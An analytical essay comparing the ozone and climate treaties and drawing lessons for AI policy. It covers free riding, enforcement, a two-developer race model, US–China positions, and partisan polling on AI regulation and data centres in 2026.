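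Campaigners can still correct particular falsehoods while the main question stays open. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), also by Baum, gives the example of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, although a survey had counted 45. But corrections work less well than people expect. In one experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

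## Why states cooperated on ozone sooner than on climate

Legislators who accept that a danger is real may still oppose limits if other countries would share the benefit without sharing the cost. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek a treaty that would nearly eliminate ozone-destroying chemicals. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. Both votes were bipartisan, so party division can't explain the change.

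### When a country gains by acting alone

Suppose N countries share an atmosphere. Cutting one unit of pollution costs a country c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit b.

- If b > c, a country gains from cutting even if nobody else does.
- If b < c < N × b, all the countries would be better off if they all cut, but each does better by leaving the cutting to the others.
- If c > N × b, the cut costs more than it is worth to the whole world.

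Free riding is a problem in the middle case, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are ten countries, and a cut by any one of them costs that country $50 (c) and gives each of the ten a benefit of $10 (b). A country that cuts alone spends $50 to gain $10. If all ten cut, each spends $50 and gains $100. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains $90 and spends nothing, so each is tempted to stay out, and if they all do, none of them gains.

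The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that Americans would have gained from making the ozone treaty's cuts even if no other country had, so the treaty was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. He compares estimates that were influential when the United States decided on each treaty. The ozone figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and he compiled the climate figures from work by Nordhaus and his fellow economist Joseph Boyer.

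| Treaty | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US if all parties complied | Benefit to the US if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | $12 billion | About zero |

American prices rose by about a fifth between 1985 and 1990, so in 1990 dollars Montreal would have cost about $25 billion and brought benefits of about $4.3 trillion. This adjustment hardly changes the comparison with Kyoto. Officials could expect each dollar spent on Montreal to bring Americans about $170 of benefits, or $65 if the United States acted alone, while a dollar spent on Kyoto would have brought them 4 cents.

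Most of the Montreal Protocol's estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of it by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strict limits and argued with the EPA until the president's economic advisers found in a study that the benefits far outweighed the costs. This is good evidence that the estimates influenced the decision rather than merely justifying it afterwards.

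If acting alone was such a bargain, it may seem odd that the United States wanted a treaty at all. The EPA's projections of ozone loss explain why:

| Year | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have helped protect the ozone layer for a few decades, after which growing CFC use elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all of the gain. The United States therefore had a reason to start without waiting for other countries and a strong reason to recruit them.

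### How far to trust the comparison

Kyoto's benefits look small partly because the treaty required little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03 °C by 2100, since developing countries had no limits and rich ones had to make only small cuts. Their figures apply to one treaty and don't show that deeper cuts by more countries would not have been worth the cost. Sunstein himself thinks a well-designed climate agreement would benefit the world.

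The two estimates also discount future benefits differently. The EPA used a fairly low discount rate for cancer deaths in the distant future, which made Montreal look better. A lower rate would have helped Kyoto too. As a rough upper limit, suppose that all of Kyoto's benefits arrived a century later and that officials switched from Nordhaus's higher rate to Stern's lower one. The benefits would be 53 times as large, or $636 billion. Kyoto's benefits would then exceed its costs, but it would return only about $2 for every dollar spent, compared with $170 for Montreal.

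Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein underrates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more people must do about it. The cost figures already reflect part of this difference, because more activities mean higher costs, but a total cost doesn't show how many people have to change what they do.

National interest, unlike environmental values, can explain why Britain and the United States switched positions between ozone and climate. Britain had a large CFC exporter, ICI, and resisted ozone controls, then became a leading supporter of climate limits. The United States did the reverse. The Kyoto targets were also easier than they looked for some countries. Russia promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when they had already fallen by 30%, and it could sell the difference to other countries.

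### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

The United States' gains from protecting the ozone layer gave India no reason to give up CFCs. No world court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be "self-enforcing", a term the economist Scott Barrett uses in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000). Its members must find it in their own interest to belong, to comply, and to punish those who don't.

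Trade restrictions were a large part of why countries cooperated on ozone. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later had to stop selling to them. Normally, each country that joins an environmental treaty makes free riding more attractive, because outsiders enjoy cleaner air without cutting their own pollution. Under the Montreal rules, each new member also reduced the market open to outsiders. Barrett explains that such sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which every country prefers to join once enough others have.

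Developing countries also needed more time and financial help. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The Protocol let developing countries increase their use for ten years before cutting it, and in 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover the cost of switching. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India had planned to expand CFC production, but signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and rich countries promised payments. In 2015, shortly before signing the Paris Agreement, India announced plans to double its coal production, and no comparable threat or offer gave it a reason to reconsider.

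Barrett cautions that payments alone enforce nothing. They replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own CFCs with the problem of getting them to pay for other countries' cuts. Rich countries had good reason to pay, because growth in the developing world would otherwise have undone what they had already achieved.

The Montreal Protocol also helped by letting its members tighten existing limits by vote. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind all members, as long as it includes a majority of both the developing and the developed members. The 50% cut in CFCs agreed in 1987 was a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed 95%, and the Europeans, who wanted a freeze. When substitutes turned out cheaper than expected, governments could go further.

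The Kyoto Protocol had no trade sanctions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require deep cuts, all at the same time. Negotiators had concentrated on the size of the cuts. The United States stayed out, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, yet neither country faced a significant penalty. When the United States left, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests in return for staying, which raised participation but reduced the real cuts.

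The World Trade Organization shows how enforcement can work against even the strongest country. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. The threat worked because President George W. Bush could avoid the European tariffs by lifting the American ones, which he did before the European tariffs took effect.

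Barrett doubted that trade restrictions would work as well for carbon as for CFCs. Two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on where each factory gets its electricity. Countries also might not believe a threat to restrict trade severely. The members of the Montreal Protocol lost little by refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders, but they would lose a great deal by refusing to trade with every country that burns too much coal.

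### Free riders abroad or losers at home

Newer research suggests that large economies would gain from cutting carbon even if no one else did. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate what an extra ton of carbon dioxide costs each economy they study, which is b in the simple model. Their estimate for the United States is $226, compared with $22 by the older method. Worldwide damage from the same ton is $1,367, the equivalent of N × b. If avoiding a ton costs $100, an American government that believes the older estimate has a reason to free ride, while one that believes the newer estimate has a reason to act alone. On the newer figures, it would pay the United States to decarbonize 86% of its economy by 2050 without any treaty, compared with about 30% on the older ones.

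The difference comes from how economists measure damage. Older studies compared each country's output with its own temperature. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) used the average temperature of the whole planet, which moves more closely with heat waves, droughts and storms. It found that a sudden rise of 1 °C reduces American output per person by more than 10% at its worst, and that the long-run loss to the world economy from 1 °C of warming is over 20%. But the planet has only one average temperature a year, so the American estimate used just 60 years of data. Bilal and Känzig urge some caution about the result, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure of 86%.

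If the new estimates are even roughly right, a government that cared only about its own citizens' income would cut emissions sharply. The United States has instead spent 2025 and 2026 dismantling its climate policy. Officials may not believe them, or free riding may never have been the main obstacle.

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018) argues that governments' climate policies were decided by domestic conflict over who would gain and who would lose. Its review of data, archives and interviews found little evidence of free riding, given how influential that theory is. If governments had held back mainly for fear of free riders, they would have acted when others acted and waited when others waited. Instead they adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without a treaty in force. Finland taxed carbon two years before the first climate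 treaty, and European governments kept to Kyoto after the United States rejected it.

Some evidence suggests that free riding did hold back action on climate. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other rich countries adopt one too, and dropped it when they refused. After a 1988 conference in Toronto, four European countries promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005, and none of them did. Barrett attributes this to how little a country gains by acting alone. But fierce opposition from domestic industries would have led to the same broken promises, and Aklin and Mildenberger argue that much of the supposed evidence for free riding is similarly ambiguous. The Senate's vote of 95 to 0 is also ambiguous, because a senator from a coal state had reason to object to the treaty whatever China did.

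Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute whether free-riding theory can be tested by checking if governments respond to one another's cuts. In the simple model, a country compares b, the benefit it gets from its own cuts, with c, what they cost it. Neither depends on what other countries do, so even a determined free rider would not respond to other countries' cuts. Countries with a high b or a low c would also act without a treaty. Evidence that governments ignored one another therefore does not refute the theory, but a theory that fits both reciprocity and its absence is hard to test. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, replied that the evidence is still missing.

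Recent American policy favours the domestic explanation. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 and cut them short in 2025. The incentive to free ride had hardly changed in that time, but the party in power had. Free riding better explains why even the most willing governments have cut emissions less than the world as a whole would want. The ozone case can't settle the dispute because both theories predict a quick response. Americans gained from acting alone, and the domestic losers were few and had other businesses.

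The two theories have different implications for AI policy. If free riding is the main obstacle, the United States and China should each accept limits once they can check that the other is keeping them, and diplomats should work on verification and sanctions. If domestic conflict is the main obstacle, even a perfectly verifiable treaty will fail as long as the owners of AI assets have more influence than their opponents, so the work has to start with domestic politics.

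So far there is evidence for both explanations. Employees of AI developers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, Axios reports, as the free-riding theory would predict. However, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have applied to their American competitors as well. California later passed a different law, which requires disclosure, without waiting for China or even Congress. Free riding doesn't easily explain this, though requiring disclosure puts developers at little competitive disadvantage.

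### Two developers who share a risk

A small example with illustrative numbers shows when racing makes sense. Two developers are each building a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both of them. If both carry on, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If one stops, the risk falls to 10%, and if both stop, it falls to zero.

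A developer that stops therefore removes 9 percentage points of risk if its rival carries on, and 10 if its rival has stopped. Let L be what a developer loses in a catastrophe and G what it gains by carrying on, and assume that G is the same whatever the rival does:

- If G is below 9% of L, each developer stops, whatever the other does.
- If G is between 9% and 10% of L, each stops only if it expects the other to stop.
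- If G is between 10% and 19% of L, each carries on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.
- If G is above 19% of L, both prefer racing to a joint stop, so they have no agreement to make.

If L is 100 and G is 15, a developer that races alone expects to gain 15 and lose 10, for a net gain of 5. If both race, each expects to gain 15 and lose 19, for a net loss of 4. If both stop, neither gains nor loses. A developer that stops while its rival races expects to lose 10, the worst outcome. So both race, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

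The result depends heavily on how large the developers think the risk is. With G still at 15% of L:

| Risk from each developer | Total risk if both race | What each developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | Races, and would refuse a joint stop |
| 10% | 19% | Races, but would be better off with a joint stop |
| 20% | 36% | Stops, even if the other races |

An agreement is needed only in the middle row. At a 5% risk the developers don't want one, and at 20% they would stop even without one. Disagreement about the risk could therefore block a deal even if both sides are honest and would keep their word. For example, a government advised by Yann LeCun and one advised by Yoshua Bengio would place themselves in different rows.

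More developers would make the problem worse. If ten developers each pose an independent 10% risk, the total risk is 65%, and it falls only to 61% if one of them stops. Stopping alone also reduces the risk less if the developers use similar methods and so tend to fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, all the systems would fail or none would, and stopping alone would not reduce the risk.

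The example leaves out everyone who is not a developer. Most people would suffer in a catastrophe but receive only a small share of the profits, so their G is much lower relative to their L. Even if both developers are content to race, the public may have good reason to stop them.

### Whether the race has a prize

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that time can resolve the prisoner's dilemma in other shared problems, but not in AI. With fish or carbon, the damage from cheating accumulates until there is less to gain from it, and the players meet repeatedly, so they can punish cheats. Joint restraint eventually becomes the best outcome for both players and for humanity. The players are then in a stag hunt, in which each will do its part if it trusts the other to do the same.

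For AI, the essay scores joint restraint at 4 for humanity but only 3 for each player, because winning the race alone would still be worth 4 to the winner. Using AI does not deplete it the way overfishing depletes fish stocks. The first player to build a vastly superior system might keep its lead permanently, leaving no later round in which others could punish it. A rival's progress or safety failures are also hard to see from outside.

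The essay then raises the best objection to its own argument, which is that the prize is worth having only if the winner can control what it has built, and racing makes that less likely. A player who understood this would rank a lone victory closer to 1 than to 4. The table above shows the same effect, with each developer stopping when the perceived risk doubles from 10% to 20%. But the essay also notes that the race can continue even if the prize is not real, as long as decision-makers believe in it.

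Its account of climate is too optimistic, because decades of growing damage have not yet produced the trust that a stag hunt needs. Its account of AI may be too pessimistic about repeated rounds. Developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so they have many chances to respond before any of them gains a permanent lead, if one ever does. Evidence can also change their behaviour quickly. Axios reports that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was temporary, but it happened in the middle of the race and without any agreement.

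Nuclear weapons complicate the essay's argument because they also offered a decisive advantage, yet governments agreed on test bans and limits on their spread. According to the essay, however, nuclear rivals could retaliate after an attack, detect one another's tests with seismographs, and spend decades on diplomacy. Rivals in AI may not be able to do any of these things.

### Few players, hidden work

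AI's main advantage over climate is the small number of players. Nearly every country burns fossil fuels, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could limit most of the dangerous work. Barrett finds that cooperation is easier in small groups whose members deal with each other often. However, a treaty would bind states, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Chesterman notes that states still have great power over those companies through markets, infrastructure and the law, but each government would have to use that power against firms it now regards as national assets.

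Members of an AI treaty could refuse to supply advanced chips to countries outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted CFC trade with non-members. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, regardless of what China does about AI safety. Bush dropped his steel tariffs because doing so would spare Florida's growers from retaliation. China can't get the chip restrictions lifted by accepting limits on AI, so they give it no reason to accept any. They also encourage China to make its own chips, and the more it succeeds, the weaker the threat of withholding them becomes. For chips to work as CFCs did under Montreal, the United States would have to offer to sell China more of them if it kept to the limits, but Amodei,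 for one, wants tighter export controls alongside any talks.

Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the CFC ban without factory inspections. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. A year later, researchers using measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

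AI training leaves no such trace. Satellite images can show a large data centre and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats computing power as one of the few things that outsiders could monitor. Monitoring it would make secret racing riskier, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that works now could be too loose a year later.

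Military value makes cooperation on AI harder than cooperation on ozone. Armed forces used halons, chemical relatives of CFCs, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but didn't expect them to win wars. AI can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers and help plan operations. A general who suspects the other side of cheating on an agreement will want to cheat too, and inspectors good enough to catch a violation might also learn military secrets.

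Barrett describes how a climate treaty with few members can push polluting industries into countries outside it, which offsets some of the cut in emissions. Building a steelworks abroad takes years, but a developer outside an AI treaty could publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, and make it available to everyone the same day. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would give China the lead, because its open-weight models are closing the gap. An agreement would therefore have to include every country with a developer near the frontier that might publish its models, even if that developer was not in the lead.

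### American and Chinese positions

The American government has treated AI mainly as a race. Its action plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in the title, and that September a White House official told the UN that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The Accord that Trump signed a year later sets no limit on what companies may build. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, so they have at least heard the case for slowing down from a developer with strong commercial reasons to oppose it.

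China has been friendlier to international institutions. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security review before offering many AI services to the public. But the review largely concerns political content, and Li proposed sharing and coordinating AI without limiting its abilities. China also declined to endorse a non-binding text on military AI that the United States and about 60 other countries supported in Seoul in 2024.

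The United States and China have agreed on one narrow restriction on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither can easily check the other's compliance, but the agreement shows that they can identify a use of AI that both consider too dangerous.

China's record on climate suggests that a state's position on emissions limits can change. In the 1990s China refused any limit on its emissions, and it joined the Kyoto Protocol only because the treaty required none. In 2014 it announced jointly with the United States that its own emissions would peak around 2030. In 2020, while the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered a second withdrawal,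 it promised for the first time to cut its total greenhouse gas emissions, to 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035.

If China had been worried mainly about American free riding, it would hardly have chosen those moments to act. It had its own reasons, including air pollution in its cities, dependence on imported oil, and a solar industry that now makes over 80% of the world's panels. But a cut of 7 to 10% is modest, and China is still building coal power stations. The joint announcement also came 17 years after Kyoto, and the change was easier because Chinese companies could sell the rest of the world what it needed to cut emissions. Hardly anyone in either country would profit that much from a limit on AI.

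## Public persuasion and party division

Ronald Reagan called the Montreal Protocol a "monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. In 1992 his Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, backed the UN climate convention, which was so uncontroversial that no senator asked for a recorded vote. Since then the two parties have moved so far apart on climate that federal policy changes direction whenever the White House changes parties.

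### How climate became a party issue

AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, by Jeffrey Heninger, uses surveys to trace the party split. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Support then rose in both parties, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. It reopened in the 1990s because Republican support fell while Democratic support stayed about the same. In Gallup polls that asked similar questions, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to over 50 in 2021.

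In his full report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Heninger blames two alliances. The first was between environmental groups, scientists and Al Gore, then a young Democratic congressman who had studied under a climate scientist. Gore led hearings in the early 1980s against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and the groups and scientists who worked closely with him never found a Republican ally of similar standing. The second was between industry and conservative think tanks. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and conservative think tanks took industry money to publish sceptics. This alliance took years to form. A major conservative think tank first published sceptical work in 1991, but most other major conservative think tanks had no public position on climate until about 1996.

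Two policy fights deepened the division during the 1990s. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon, and each exemption for a favoured industry encouraged others to ask for one. Clinton dropped the tax, and in 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, partly by attacking members who had voted for it. In 1997 the administration ran a media campaign for the Kyoto Protocol. Surveys before and after found that overall opinion had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the president's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

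Most voters cannot judge climate science, so they look at who supports a policy. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American climate coverage. They found that news reports carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters tended to become more sceptical afterwards. On this account, Republicans became sceptical partly because they heard Gore and Clinton support climate action. Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* recruited many new activists but did not change overall public opinion.

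### Whether the split was avoidable

Heninger thinks the party division over climate change was avoidable. Republicans had also believed in small government under Reagan, so ideology cannot explain why they turned against climate policy only in the 1990s. The general bitterness of American politics cannot explain it either. A 2021 survey of 17 rich countries found no significant gap between left and right on climate change in seven of them. These included South Korea and France, whose politics are about as divided as those of the United States.

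In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises other movements above all to make allies in both parties and to keep trying after a split begins. Gore, for example, could have made his film with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Heninger also warns against proposing badly designed laws and losing, and against taking up unrelated causes to please allies, because more people agree with a movement about the environment than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He wants people who work on AI safety to follow this advice now, while most of the public is still undecided.

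In *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a critic on the forum LessWrong agrees that the split happened but isn't convinced that campaigners could have prevented it. Heninger offers little evidence that Republicans or conservative think tanks would have welcomed campaigners in the early 1990s, and he doesn't work out what would have happened if campaigners had tried. The critic suggests that the split was inevitable once environmentalists proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies, because both sides were strong enough to win over a major party.

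The survey of rich countries fits the critic's theory better than Heninger allows. The seven countries without a significant gap are Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Six of them import nearly all their fossil fuels, and Britain imports more than it exports, so none has an industry like the one that funded American sceptics. The timing also counts against the warning about unrelated causes as an explanation of how the split began, because Heninger concedes that it is unclear how far environmental groups had taken up such causes by the early 1990s. Those causes may still have made the division harder to repair.

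If the critic is right, AI safety campaigners can do less about party division than Heninger hopes, since AI companies also stand to lose a great deal from strict limits. Campaigners would still lose little by following his advice to court both parties, even if it failed.

### Why Americans gave up spray cans

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who led an expedition to study the ozone hole in 1986, argues in *Solvable* (2024) that people solve environmental problems when the danger is personal, when they can perceive it, and when practical remedies exist. Ozone loss met all three conditions. It threatened people with skin cancer, satellite pictures showed the hole, and people could switch from aerosol sprays to products such as roll-on deodorant.

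American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half within a few years of Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning, according to Sunstein. The federal ban followed in 1978 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode in which Solomon draws lessons for AI, makes the international response sound more sudden. Its summary describes all 198 nations gathering in Montreal two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole, but only about two dozen countries signed the treaty at first, and membership did not become universal until 2009.

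The dates also complicate Solomon's second condition. Nobody could see any ozone damage in 1975, so the people who stopped buying sprays acted on a chemical theory. A personal danger and an easy remedy seem to have been enough to persuade them. The visible hole mattered later, when governments were deciding how far to restrict CFCs.

Ozone could have become a party issue too. In 1987 Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead of relying on a treaty. The press ridiculed him and Reagan sided with the negotiators, so Republican voters never got a clear signal to oppose controls.

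AI only partly meets Solomon's conditions. Workers who fear losing their jobs have a personal reason to worry, and people can see data centres. But nobody can see a system becoming harder to control, and consumers cannot make AI safer by switching brands, the way shoppers could protect the ozone layer by buying pump bottles instead of aerosol cans.

### What Americans think about AI, by party

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, but the gap between them varies widely from poll to poll. The most useful survey is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the center put the same questions to mostly the same people in winter and summer. Three other surveys used different wording for their questions about regulation: Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but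 They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in late spring, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on the same subject from September. In *Trump and AI* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between safety and innovation.

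| View (shortened) | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 17 Feb–20 March | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The same | 16 June–19 July | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Favours regulating AI | Published 5 March | 56% | 61% | Axios |
| Wants strict regulation because of AI's risks, not minimal regulation to promote innovation | 5 July–1 Aug | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
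| Wants more regulation of AI | Early October | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | 24–28 Sept | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 15–16 Sept | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |

The party gap on whether AI is moving too fast was 5 points around the start of June and 22 in late September. In between, the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown and President Trump dismissed the idea. Republicans may have followed him, but the two surveys are hard to compare because different pollsters ran them, with different methods and slightly different questions. Annenberg has repeatedly asked its panel the same question on regulation and found no widening of the gap up to July. The panel has not yet answered that question since Trump spoke, so nobody can say whether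 the September gap is a trend.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how to deal with other countries on AI than about safety. In May, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), similar shares of both parties in the AP-NORC poll want AI kept under human control, but Republicans care more about competing with China, while Democrats care more about environmental harm. A treaty on AI would therefore start with less Republican support than a domestic safety law.

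Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll from two weeks earlier saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Support for a slowdown seems to weaken when people consider competition with China, which is the argument opponents usually make.

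Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

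### Support and priority in the 2026 midterms

Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how anyone votes. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. That was about level with crime and taxes but well below inflation and the cost of living, at 61%.

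Estimates of how much AI mattered in November depend on how pollsters asked. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3% named data centres as their most important issue. The pollster also asked a random half of that survey's sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that those positions hadn't influenced them at all, and only 33% of that half said "a lot" or "some". Polls that ask people directly how much AI influences their vote probably exaggerate its importance.

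Local campaigns against data centres did far better than AI did as a national issue. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on 3 November, slightly more than Stan did, and supporters of restrictions won 46 of them. In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates.

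Data centres have become to AI what spray cans were to ozone loss, because they meet Solomon's conditions. Voters expect a data centre to raise their own electricity bills, they can see it, and they can stop it by voting no. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 23% of respondents named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, the most common answer, while 15% named harm from AI. Giving up spray cans removed a large part of the danger, but rejecting a data centre achieves less, because the developer usually builds it in another town and trains the same model there.

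The margins also suggest that it could be hard to win votes for AI safety laws. The restrictive side averaged 81% on general measures about whether people wanted data centres, but only 51% on procedural rules that never mentioned them, such as a requirement for a public vote on large projects. The safety laws that American states have passed so far are mostly procedural, and a safety framework is even harder to picture than a zoning rule.

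### Whether leaders or voters are dividing first

Party leaders are further apart on AI regulation than their voters are. Trump repealed his Democratic predecessor's AI order and tried to override state laws, while 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his handling of AI, while 40% approved and 18% disapproved. Voters without a settled opinion are the most likely to adopt their party's position later, as Republicans did on climate in the 1990s.

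There are early signs of this in public attitudes to AI. In a Rutgers survey in late 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The survey used volunteers from online panels, who may not represent the country well, but a change in the average quality of AI can hardly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Between the two dates, the presidency had changed hands and the leaders of AI companies had become frequent visitors to the White House. Support for strict regulation has not split in the same way.

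Republican leaders are also less united on AI than they became on climate. A Politico article, *Poll* (2026), reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee blocked the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that her fellow Republican Ted Cruz wanted, because it would have overridden her state's protections for musicians and children. Republican opponents of the industry give their party's voters leaders to follow, while Republicans worried about climate had fewer and fewer such leaders after 1994. The article also reports that many Democrats preferred to wait until after November's election to advance AI legislation. Waiting may bring a stronger bill, but it also makes Republicans more likely to see the bill as a Democratic one.

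Opposition to data centres grew among voters before candidates took it up. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to having a data centre nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

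These victories could pull the issue towards one party. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters in a poll published by Climate Power, a campaign group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Heninger recommends local issues because they bring together people who disagree about everything else, and a fight over a data centre in rural Ohio does that well. He adds that a movement should not let one such partnership define it. If climate groups present data centres as a Democratic issue and AI safety groups join them, Republican voters could learn to distrust warnings about AI as they did warnings about carbon.

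### What message experiments have found

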